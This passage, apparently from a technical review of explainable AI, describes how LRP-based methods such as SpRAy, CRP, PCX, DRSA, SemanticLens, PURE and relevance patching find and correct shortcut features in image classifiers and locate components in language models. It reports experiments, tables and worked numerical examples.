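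The researchers tested the suspected shortcut by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model detected a horse. Across the test set, it also detected a considerably higher proportion of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones. The edits show that the tag can cause the classification, which the clusters alone could not show. However, manual inspection had already uncovered the tag, so this example shows only that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut.

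The aeroplane class is better evidence, because SpRAy revealed something there that a manual check of all 20 classes had missed. The network needed square inputs, so its developers had extended each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain strips of sky. The eigenvalues for the class had unusually large gaps, and one small cluster contained maps with strong relevance on the top and bottom borders.

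Lapuschkin and colleagues then made the images square in other ways. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score, random noise the most and strips of uniform sky blue the least. On roughly 4,700 photographs without the aeroplane label, adding uniform strips raised the score, while noise, mirrored image content and cropping lowered it. Strips at the top and bottom had a stronger effect than strips at the sides.

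This comes closer to a general account than anything in the maps themselves. The cluster suggested that plain borders count towards "aeroplane", and this hypothesis correctly predicted how the score would change on thousands of images of other things. The edits were essential because the maps used the alpha-beta rule, whose results tend to lose information about the class. A map can also locate relevance on a strip of sky, but only the edits with noise and random colours showed that the network was responding to the lack of structure and, to a lesser degree, to the colour.

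Comparing accuracy between groups of images is a weaker test of what a model uses than editing the images. Both models were better at detecting horses in photographs with hurdles, but this does not establish that both used the hurdles. In the network's maps, relevance fell on the horse and the rider's knees. Horses photographed from the front in mid-jump have an unusually tall and narrow outline, which may have made them easier to recognise. Erasing the hurdles would test more directly whether the models relied on them.

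### A thousand classes and the hidden layers

Reading eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes but not for ImageNet's 1,000. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated this step with a separability score, which is high when the clusters in a class are compact and far apart. They averaged the score over several ways of clustering each class and ranked the classes by this average.

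In the maps of VGG-16, they used this to find a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, two watermarks on pictures of cartons, and the heads of shop mannequins in pictures of stoles. The class "laptop" stood out because it contained many near-copies of one computer-generated picture, with different patterns on the laptop's lid.

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked by hand for suspected shortcuts in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of a suspected shortcut. In the other two samples, the score was little better than chance at identifying them, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained suspected shortcuts. The score therefore helps in deciding where to look first, but a low score does not rule out a shortcut. They found the same limitation when they coloured a fifth of the images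 of one handwritten digit. A network trained with coloured eights tended to mistake other coloured digits for an eight, yet its separability score was close to zero.

Anders and colleagues also clustered relevance from hidden layers, where a feature may be represented more consistently than in the pixels. The best layer varied between classes. For "laptop" and "mountain bike", the clusters were clearest in the input. For "swimming trunks", they were clearest in the fourth layer, where the two most distinct clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third most distinct cluster contained bare male torsos, which the researchers counted as a shortcut because a torso is not part of the garment.

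That verdict depends on what "swimming trunks" should mean, which the relevance values cannot determine. A shop that sorts its photographs with this network might find its behaviour acceptable. A watermark is an easy case because nobody thinks it belongs to the concept, but many features that occur with an object are harder to classify.

### Removing a shortcut

A survey also supplies two sets of images, with and without the suspected feature, and these can be used to correct the network. Anders and colleagues proposed two methods. The first adds the feature to images of all classes, or to their hidden activations, and continues the training, so that the feature no longer helps to tell the classes apart. The second leaves the weights alone and inserts an additional layer:

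$$h(x)=(I-vv^{T})\,x+vv^{T}z$$

Here x is a list of activations, v is a direction of length 1 that separates images with the feature from images without it, and z is the average activations of images without it. The layer gives every image the same value along v as z has, and leaves directions perpendicular to v unchanged. With v = (1, 0), z = (1, 3) and x = (5, 2), the result is (1, 2).

The second method assumes that everything else the network needs lies at right angles to v. If the direction for "watermark" partly overlaps with the direction for "truck", the layer also removes some information about trucks. Anders and colleagues report that their methods significantly reduced the networks' reliance on shortcuts. A correction that has the expected effect also supports the original diagnosis, because it changes the network rather than only describing it.

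### Models trained without labels

Many image models now learn from huge collections without class labels, and other developers build classifiers on top of these models. A shortcut in such a model can spread to every classifier built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for shortcuts with BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. BiLRP assigns relevance to pairs of features, one from each image.

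They first examined PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images. A classifier built on it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. The data came from two sources. The classifier was correct on every image from the older source, which contained no COVID-19 cases, but its accuracy on the newer, more varied source was only 75.2%. In the newer source, it raised false alarms for 40% of the X-rays from patients without COVID-19. BiLRP traced the similarity between two X-rays of COVID-19 patients to lettering that appeared on both. Unlike comparing the sources, using BiLRP didn't require knowing where each image came from.

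BiLRP traced the similarity of two garbage trucks in the general-purpose model CLIP to a logo in the corner. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself. For pictures of fish, all three responded to the people holding them. Kauffmann and colleagues tested the effects on larger sets of images. When they inserted the logo into every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier based on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they kept only fish pictures with people in them and balanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. These falls are moderate, so the classifiers must have used other features as well, which a striking explanation of two images can easily obscure.

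An average map did prove useful in their study of anomaly detection, where a model learns what normal products look like and flags defects. Their model, D2Neighbors, measures an image's distance from its nearest normal examples. Pixel maps mostly highlighted the defects, with some relevance scattered over the background. The researchers then added a step that converts the image into frequencies, from broad shading to fine detail, and back again. This step leaves the model's output unchanged but allows LRP to stop at the frequencies and assign relevance to them.

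A frequency means the same thing in every image, so these maps could be averaged. Much of the unexplained relevance came from very fine detail. This suggested that smoother images, which the dataset did not contain, would cause errors. When the photographs were shrunk with a better method, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had earlier found shortcuts in every anomaly detector it examined, with a different pattern in each.

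### How well the procedure works in other hands

Most of these discoveries involve a watermark or another mark that is easy to see once someone points it out. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried SpRAy on less obvious shortcuts and with very little data. They trained the standard network ResNet-18 on five datasets:

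- **Squares:** artificial images of a dark or bright square, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut.
- **CelebA Smiling:** faces with or without a smile, with a watermark that is more or less transparent.
- **CelebA Blond:** faces with or without blond hair, with gender as the shortcut.
- **Camelyon17:** tissue with or without cancer, with a colour tint that depends on the hospital.
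- **Follicles:** ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with their size as the shortcut.

For all but the last, they made a symmetric version, in which the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the images of both classes, and an asymmetric version, in which this held for only one class. Each version had 1,000 images for training and validation, and as few as ten images in a class broke the pattern. On the symmetric version of Squares, the network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, but its accuracy on new images was 51.1% when all four combinations of label and shortcut counted equally.

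Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to work out which images contained the shortcut. The table gives the share of correct labels in the worst and best of the four groups that SpRAy produced:

| Dataset | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 81.8% | 100% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 98.4% | 100% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 20.0% | 99.4% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 64.5% | 99.8% |
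| Follicles | 63.4% | 96.5% |

They got no usable labels for either version of CelebA Blond or for the asymmetric CelebA Smiling, and they got labels for only one class of the symmetric Camelyon17. SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only six of them (20%) belonged there.

Even to get these results, the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand on t-SNE plots and similar displays, after trying many settings, because automatic clustering almost never worked. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same clusters. The readability of the heatmaps made little difference, since clear maps of faces led to poor clusters and less attractive maps of the squares led to good ones. Good clusters seemed to depend on maps resembling others in their group and differing from those in other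 groups.

Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have revealed other shortcuts. In Camelyon17, it grouped images with a black bar across them, which happened to occur in only one class. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. The network may well have used these features, but Delzer and Bender did not test this. Their figures measure how well SpRAy labels one particular shortcut, which is harder than alerting someone to a problem. The tiny groups also made the task unusually difficult.

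They went on to compare five methods of correction. P-ClArC is the projection method of Anders and colleagues, here with some further training. RR-ClArC instead penalises the network during training for responding to the direction v. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) doesn't use relevance maps or group labels. It generates altered images that change the network's answer, asks a teacher whether the true class has changed, and adds the images where it has not to the training data. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four groups, for the datasets with usable SpRAy labels:

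| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC, true labels | P-ClArC, SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
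| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

P-ClArC improved every network, even with SpRAy's imperfect labels, so relevance maps can help repair a network. RR-ClArC was less reliable. The other two methods, which reweight the data or retrain the last layer on balanced groups, usually helped less. CFKD was best on six of the nine dataset versions when the other methods had the true labels. However, its teacher was a second network trained on unbiased data, in place of a human expert, and Bender is one of CFKD's developers. Small differences in the table mean little, because the researchers often had to choose settings using two validation images per rare group.

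### Beyond the clusters

SpRAy can only sort the maps it receives. In the horse study, no photograph of a car carried the source tag, so a survey of car maps could not have shown that adding the tag to a car photograph makes the network classify it as a horse. SpRAy can also miss rare strategies. With 1,000 maps, each map is linked to about seven neighbours. If a strategy occurs in only five images, each of them has at most four neighbours of its own kind, and its remaining links lead to other maps. The five images therefore cannot form a separate group, however distinctive they are.

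Clustering also doesn't identify what the examples in a cluster have in common, so someone has to look at them, make a guess and test it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the borders. Researchers can describe clusters by hidden features instead of pixels, as in the work on prototypes in the next section, but those features need interpretation too.

Finally, clusters do not show how features combine. Suppose every horse photograph in a dataset contains both a horse and a tag, and every map divides the relevance equally between them. The network might require both, like the AND network, or accept either, like the OR network. The maps are the same in both cases, so they form a single cluster, and more data of the same kind would only enlarge it. Erasing the tag from one photograph would distinguish the two networks.

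## Concept-level relevance for hidden units

Many hidden units respond to a recognisable feature such as fur, wheels or lettering, so they might show what the images in a cluster have in common. LRP already assigns relevance to every hidden unit as it propagates relevance back to the pixels. Several methods use these values to identify the features that contributed to a decision, and some combine the results over a whole dataset.

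### One map for each unit

The experiment with foxes suggested that people need to know what a network responds to as well as where. The maps of a bird classifier in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* also show only where, because they mostly highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species.

Part of the problem is that an ordinary map adds up all the relevance that reaches a pixel, whichever hidden units it came through. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced in that paper, keeps the routes separate:

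1. Run the network on an image, choose an output, and pass its relevance back to a hidden layer, as in ordinary LRP.
2. Keep the relevance of one unit in that layer and set the relevance of all the others to zero.
3. Pass the remaining relevance down to the pixels, which gives a map for that unit alone.
4. Repeat this for each unit of interest, usually those with the highest relevance.

The only change to the message formula is an extra factor:

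$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = [k \in \theta]\;\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

The bracket is 1 if k belongs to the chosen set θ and 0 otherwise. In a convolutional layer, θ usually contains whole channels. A channel consists of all the units that apply the same filter at different positions, so its units presumably detect the same feature.

A small example shows how one pixel's relevance can divide between two channels. Suppose a network scores images for the class "tomato" from two pixels, p and q, which both have the value 1. One channel responds to red and the other to corners, which count against a tomato:

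$$\text{red} = \mathrm{ReLU}(3p+q) = 4, \qquad \text{corner} = \mathrm{ReLU}(3p-q) = 2, \qquad f = \text{red} - \text{corner} = 2$$

The basic rule gives the channels relevances of 4 and −2, and CRP divides these among the pixels:

| Map | Pixel p | Pixel q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red channel only | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Corner channel only | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Ordinary map | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the ordinary map, p appears irrelevant. This is correct for small changes to p, which leave the output at 2. But the separate maps show that p's colour is strong evidence for "tomato" and its shape is equally strong evidence against it.

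Each map's total equals the relevance of its channel, which helps in comparing features of different sizes. In a picture of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that the fur contributed more to the class score than the eye did. The ordinary heatmap gave the opposite impression because the eye's relevance was concentrated in a few bright pixels, while the fur's was spread over many.

CRP can also follow relevance through chosen channels in several layers. For a picture of a bee-eater, a channel that seemed to detect animals on branches drew on channels in lower layers for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. However, restricting relevance in one layer does not stop the layers below from mixing it. When Gu and colleagues used the positive rule, eight units in a dense layer had almost identical pixel maps. CRP therefore depends on a suitable propagation rule as much as ordinary LRP does.

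### Choosing examples by relevance

A channel's map shows where it detected something. To find out what it detects, researchers usually collect the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which the channel has the most relevance for a chosen output. They rank each image x by either the sum or the maximum over the channel's positions i:

$$T_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x\,|\,\theta), \qquad T_{\max}(x) = \max_i R_i(x\,|\,\theta)$$

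Under the basic rule, a unit's relevance is its activation times the gradient. If a unit has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.1 on one image, its relevance is 1. If it has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 2 on another, its relevance is 8. Ranking the images by activation puts the first one higher, although the unit hardly affected the output there.

In a VGG-16 network, this helped identify a shortcut. The relevance map for a photograph of a safe highlighted a band across the middle, which contained a faint watermark. The images that most activated the channels responsible suggested that these channels detected white strokes. The images for which the channels were most relevant suggested, more specifically, that the network used them to detect written characters. Achtibat and colleagues then switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another and concluded that the watermark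 had supported the classification but not decided it.

They also looked for other classes in which one of these channels was highly relevant. Pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers carried similar watermarks. But the same channel helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing the channel for every class could harm legitimate decisions. Delzer and Bender raise the same objection to P-ClArC, which applies a single projection to all classes even though a shortcut for one class may be a valid feature of another.

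Relevance can also distinguish channels that look redundant. Four VGG-16 channels all responded to buttons or keys and had similar activations. For the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four into a single "button" feature would have hidden these differences, which the network used.

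However, examples chosen by relevance reflect both what a channel detects and how later layers use it for one output. Selecting by relevance leaves out an image that strongly activates the channel if the activation doesn't affect that output, even though the same activation could matter for another class or after someone edits the later layers. Describing the channel's general role therefore requires examples chosen by activation as well as examples chosen by relevance.

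The main evidence that these explanations help readers is the border experiment, where people predicted more accurately with CRP than with LRP. Participants with CRP recognised 89.1% of the cases where the border had affected the result, but they also reported an effect in 27.4% of the cases where it had not. Naming a feature may therefore encourage people to believe the network relied on it.

### Prototypes of typical decisions

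CRP explains one decision at a time. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, extend it to whole classes with a method called prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). For every training image of a class, they record the relevance of each channel in a layer. They then fit a Gaussian mixture to these lists, which describes them as several overlapping clouds:

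$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\,\mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Here ν is an image's list of relevances, μ_i is the centre of cloud i, Σ_i is its spread in each direction, and λ_i is its share of the images. Each centre is a prototype, a typical way of arriving at the class. PCX groups decisions by the channels involved, whereas SpRAy usually groups them by the position of relevance in the image.

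We can then compare a new decision with the nearest prototype. Suppose a flamingo prototype has relevances of 4 for feathers, 3 for red and 1 for water, and a new photograph has 4, 1 and 3. The difference is (0, −2, 2), so the network relied less than usual on red and more on water. A decision with a low probability under the mixture is unusual for the class.

To test the lists, Dreyer and colleagues took eight similar animal classes, computed one prototype for each, and measured how often new images matched the prototype of their own class. Guessing would give 12.5%. They also measured how well the mixture recognised images from other classes of the same family as outliers, where guessing would score 50:

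| Basis of the lists | Matching, VGG-16 (%) | Matching, EfficientNet (%) | Outliers, VGG-16 | Outliers, EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 56.4 | 71.3 | 70.9 | 82.8 |
| Gradient times input | 56.2 | 50.8 | 70.4 | 72.9 |
| LRP, composite rule | 42.3 | 50.2 | 65.6 | 68.2 |
| Highest activation | 27.5 | 36.1 | 54.3 | 57.3 |

Relevance separated the classes much better than activation did. Some of this advantage may arise because relevance starts at the logit of one class and so already contains information about that class. The composite rule usually gives more readable heatmaps than the epsilon rule, but it did worse here, so the best rule for pixels is evidently not always the best one for hidden units.

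The advantage was much smaller when Dreyer and colleagues switched off the channels with the highest values in the nearest prototype and measured the fall in the class score. On VGG-16, the result was 12.2 for the epsilon rule and 11.9 for the highest activation. Describing each class in finer detail, with more prototypes, did not significantly improve the result.

PCX can also detect images unlike the training data. For networks trained on 200 kinds of birds, it scored 98.0 out of 100 on average at separating bird photographs from unrelated pictures, compared with 92.0 for the network's own confidence. On two other datasets, an existing method did slightly better. PCX also failed to flag a blurred picture that a VGG-16 network labelled "Windsor tie". It rated the decision as typical because blur was highly relevant in one of the tie prototypes. Many of the training pictures of ties had a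 low resolution.

A model's typical decision can rely on an irrelevant feature, as when the main prototype for "carton" relied on a Chinese watermark. Cartons with cats in them formed a group of outliers until Dreyer and colleagues allowed more prototypes. The prototypes also revealed wrong labels, including tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car". However, researchers must choose the number of prototypes, and the estimates of spread become unstable when a class has few images.

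### Learned directions instead of single channels

CRP and PCX treat each channel as a feature, but a network may spread a feature over several channels. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, search for combinations of channels instead. Their method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), inserts a step that rotates the list of activations into new directions and immediately rotates it back. The network's output stays the same, but LRP can assign relevance to the directions in between. A group of directions U_k (a subspace) receives

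$$R_k = (U_k^{T}a)^{T}(U_k^{T}c), \qquad c_j = \frac{R_j}{a_j}$$

where a is the list of activations and c_j the relevance of channel j per unit of its activation.

Suppose two channels have activations of 3 and 1 and relevances of 3 and 1, so that c = (1, 1). The channels can be replaced by two new directions, (1, 1)/√2, which measures the sum of the activations, and (1, −1)/√2, which measures their difference. The first receives a relevance of (4/√2)(2/√2) = 4 and the second receives none. The decision appears to have two separate contributions when described by channel, but in the new directions it depends only on the sum. Both descriptions conserve the total relevance of 4, so conservation cannot determine which one corresponds to the network's features.

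For each class, Chormai and colleagues collected 10,000 lists of activations from 500 training images and divided the layer into four subspaces. Their objective favours subspaces that have very high relevance in some images, but penalises a division that leaves any subspace with little relevance overall. For "basketball", the four subspaces in VGG-16 corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

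To test whether the subspaces picked out different evidence, the researchers removed image patches in the order given by all four maps at once. They measured the area under the curve of the class score, so a lower number means that the score fell sooner:

| Division of the layer | VGG-16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary map) | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Four random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
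| Subspaces learned from activations | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

Even a random division lowered the score, so the comparison with the ordinary map overstates the benefit of DRSA. Compared with subspaces learned from activations alone, DRSA had a clear advantage on VGG-16 but none on the newer NFNet-F0. On ResNet-18, the difference was smaller than the largest error margin of 0.40. Relevance thus helps find distinct features in some networks, but activations already contain much of the information needed.

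A test with watermarks provides stronger evidence. Chormai and colleagues used the heatmaps to identify one of the four "carton" subspaces as a watermark detector. Ranking images by its relevance placed a watermarked image above an unmarked one 90.9% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best SpRAy cluster. They then added watermarks to a quarter of the images in four similar classes, which lowered the network's accuracy across the five classes from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's excess relevance from the carton score raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images raised it by 4.8 points but required making those images first.

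DRSA can also describe several classes together. Chormai and colleagues learned eight subspaces from six kinds of butterfly and linked a subspace to a class if the class's upper-quartile relevance exceeded the 85th percentile for all butterflies. Among the ten resulting links, monarchs and admirals shared a subspace for white dots, but each also had one for its own orange pattern. Such links start to show how a network distinguishes classes, and they could be tested by experiments such as painting over the white dots. Chormai and colleagues did not run such experiments, so the links remain correlations.

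### A searchable description of every unit

Inspecting examples by hand is impractical for a network with thousands of units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that automates the work. SemanticLens collects the images that activate a unit most and uses CRP to crop each one to the part that mattered for the activation. It then converts each crop into a list of numbers using a second model such as CLIP, which gives similar lists to images and text with similar meanings. The average of the crops' lists becomes the unit's description. Thirty examples per unit were enough for stable averages on ImageNet.

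A user can then search for "palm tree" and find the units with the most similar descriptions. A unit's score is its similarity to the search text minus its similarity to an empty text, so a unit with similarities of 0.28 and 0.21 scores 0.07. CRP separately measures how relevant each unit is for a class. A unit's description therefore doesn't depend on the output under study, which avoids the difficulty with examples chosen by relevance.

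In a ResNet-50, more than a hundred units matched "dog", but none matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. For the class "ox", the relevant units included some for horns but also for palm trees, carts and Indian people. Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 more classes by comparing the units with lists of valid and spurious features. In every class, the network used some features that did not belong to the object, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

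The ox result was checked with artificial pictures that contained the spurious features but no ox. With a single feature, the "ox" logit was almost always lower than in real ox pictures. When an Indian person, a cart and palm trees appeared together, "ox" was among the network's five most likely answers in over half of the pictures. The audit had therefore found features that could influence the output without the animal, but the artificial pictures were needed to measure how much.

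Dreyer and colleagues also asked more than 200 people to judge the example images. The participants' answers correlated at over 0.74 with automatic measures of how clear a unit's theme was, how similar two units were, and whether one unit had several themes. These correlations support using the measures to decide which units are easy to interpret, but they do not establish that the text labels are correct or that people who read them can predict what the network will do.

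### Units with several meanings

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a ResNet unit that responds to both hairy dogs and mazes. If the images that activate it most strongly are mostly dogs, a person will probably label it "dog" and then conclude that the network uses dog features to recognise mazes. An automatic label can also fail, because the average of dog and maze pictures may resemble neither. The SemanticLens paper links unit 179 of one layer to long fur in one passage and to an Indian person in another. This may be a numbering error, but a polysemantic unit would produce the same contradiction.

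Networks may develop such units because they have more features to represent than units available. Measured with SemanticLens, the narrow ResNet-18 had more polysemantic units than wider networks, and units in vision transformers were less clear than those in convolutional networks. Training with a penalty on activations made units clearer and less polysemantic, but this is little help to someone who has to explain an existing network.

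PURE splits a unit after training, on the assumption that each meaning has its own circuit. A maze and a dog may activate the same unit, but through different units in the layer below. For each of the 100 images that activate unit k most, PURE calculates how much every lower unit i contributed:

$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

This method applies the basic rule starting from a hidden unit instead of the output. A clustering algorithm divides the 100 lists into two groups, and each group becomes a virtual unit. For a new image, the closest group indicates which meaning is active.

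Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on three ResNets. They used CLIP to measure whether the pictures within each group resembled one another and differed from those in the other group. PURE produced more distinct groups than clustering by the whole layer's activations. For example, one unit responded to vegetation on the horizon, but the layer's activations also changed with aeroplanes and boats, which were irrelevant to that unit. However, CLIP measures visual similarity, so a good score does not prove that the network treats the groups differently. PURE also divides every unit into the number of groups the user asks for, even if the unit has only one meaning.

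Sparse autoencoders replace the whole set of units instead of splitting them one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations a from a longer list of features z, only a few of which are active at once:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wa + b), \qquad \hat a = Dz + d$$

Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the constants b and d to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

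The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations â, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose dogs activate units 1 and 2 of a layer, while mazes activate units 1 and 3. Unit 1 is polysemantic, but the autoencoder can represent the dog activations (2, 2, 0) with one feature and the maze activations (2, 0, 2) with another. LRP can then assign relevance to these features as it does to ordinary units.

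The autoencoder's rebuilt activations usually differ somewhat from the originals, and the relevance that passes through this difference is not assigned to any feature. The features also need labels. SemanticLens could supply them, but Dreyer and colleagues tested it on ordinary units, not autoencoder features.

### Labelled units as a general account

With these tools, an auditor could list every relevant unit for a class, with a label and an average relevance for each. Unlike pixel maps, this list names the network's features. But the auditor can't use the list alone to predict the network's output for a new image, because the relevance of units for that image is available only after the network has produced the output. To predict the output beforehand, the auditor needs a rule that connects visible features to units and units to the output.

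Average relevance does not supply this rule, just as a single pixel map could not tell AND from OR. If two units, h₁ and h₂, both have the value 1 in every ox picture and an average relevance of 1, the output of 2 could come from any of these functions:

| Output | Fall in output after removing one unit |
|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ | 1 |
| Twice the AND of h₁ and h₂ | 2 |
| Twice the OR of h₁ and h₂ | 0 |

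The pictures of people, carts and palm trees illustrate the problem in a real network. The network might simply add the effects of these features, or the effect of one might depend on the others, and we can't tell which from the average relevance of each unit. PCX also records which units tend to be relevant together, but features can occur together in photographs without interacting in the network.

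The list may also be incomplete. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens on a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. They found units for red skin, plasters and rulers, none of which should affect the diagnosis, and removed the 40 of 512 units in the penultimate layer that they had labelled as spurious. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, but adding a red tint to pictures without melanoma still lowered accuracy by more than 20%. Only retraining on altered images greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to these features, so much of the influence of redness must have passed through units they had not labelled as spurious.

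## Interventions on the parts that relevance selects

Removing a relevant unit and measuring the output can show how units combine, which a list of relevant units does not. Researchers routinely run such experiments on language models. A large model has far too many units to test one by one, so since 2025 some researchers have used LRP to decide which ones to test.

### Patching activations

Activation patching replaces the activation of one component of a model with the value it has for another input. A common test case is indirect object identification. After "Then, John and Mary went to the park. John gave a book to", a model should continue with "Mary". A second prompt exchanges the two names, so its correct continuation is "John". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, overwrites one component's activation with its value from the second, and measures the effect on the output:

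$$c(n)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(x\,|\,n\leftarrow n(x'))-L(x)\big]$$

Here n is the component, x the original prompt, x′ the second prompt, and L the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The average is over many pairs of prompts. If L is 3 in the normal run and −1 after the replacement, the component's effect on that pair is −4.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that testing each component takes a separate run of the model, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of components. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model, has 458,752 neurons (the hidden units in its MLP blocks). Testing each one at five token positions on 300 pairs of prompts would take almost 690 million runs.

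Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a much cheaper approximation. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

$$\hat c_{\text{AtP}}(n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^{T}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial n}\right]$$

One run on each prompt and one backward pass give this estimate for every component. The estimate is exact only if the output changes in proportion to the activation, and it often does not.

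For example, suppose LayerNorm receives (3, −3). The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3, so the result is (1, −1). If the second prompt supplies (−3, 3), the result becomes (−1, 1), and the first output falls by 2. But small changes to the input leave the result at (1, −1), so the gradient is zero and attribution patching predicts no effect.

### Replacing gradients with LRP coefficients

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep this procedure but take the multiplier from LRP. The relevance of a component is its activation times a coefficient ρ, which LRP calculates on the way back from the output. Relevance patching (RelP) uses this coefficient in place of the gradient:

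$$\hat c_{\text{RelP}}(n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^{T}\rho_n(x)\right]$$

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calculates ρ as a gradient with a modified backward pass, so relevance patching takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

Under the basic rule, ρ is the gradient. Relevance patching therefore differs from attribution patching only where Jafari and colleagues used other transformer rules. They treated the divisor in the normalisation layers as a constant and applied the identity rule to activation functions. In the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, which multiply pairs of activations in their MLP blocks, they also used the half rule.

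In the LayerNorm example, treating the standard deviation as the constant 3 correctly predicts a fall of 2. But if the second prompt had supplied (6, −6), the same rule would have predicted a rise of 1, although the result would have stayed at (1, −1). Neither approximation is always better, so only experiments can show which works better in real models.

Jafari and colleagues compared both approximations with true activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The table gives the correlation with the true effects, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching:

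| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
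| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

The improvement is largest for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.006 there, while relevance patching reached 0.956. This is some of the best evidence for LRP so far, because it compares relevance with the measured effects of changing the network. It also shows that the LRP rules for transformers do more than make maps look cleaner.

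For attention outputs, the gain was small in five of the eight models, and in GPT-2 Small relevance patching did slightly worse than attribution patching. Attribution patching was already accurate in most of these models, and Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention. The results were much weaker for Qwen2-7B, by far the largest model. Its best correlation was 0.622, so relevance patching accounted for at most about 39% of the variation in the true effects. One model is not enough to establish a trend with size, but this result is a reason to check the approximation again before relying on it in larger models.

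### When the approximation misses a component

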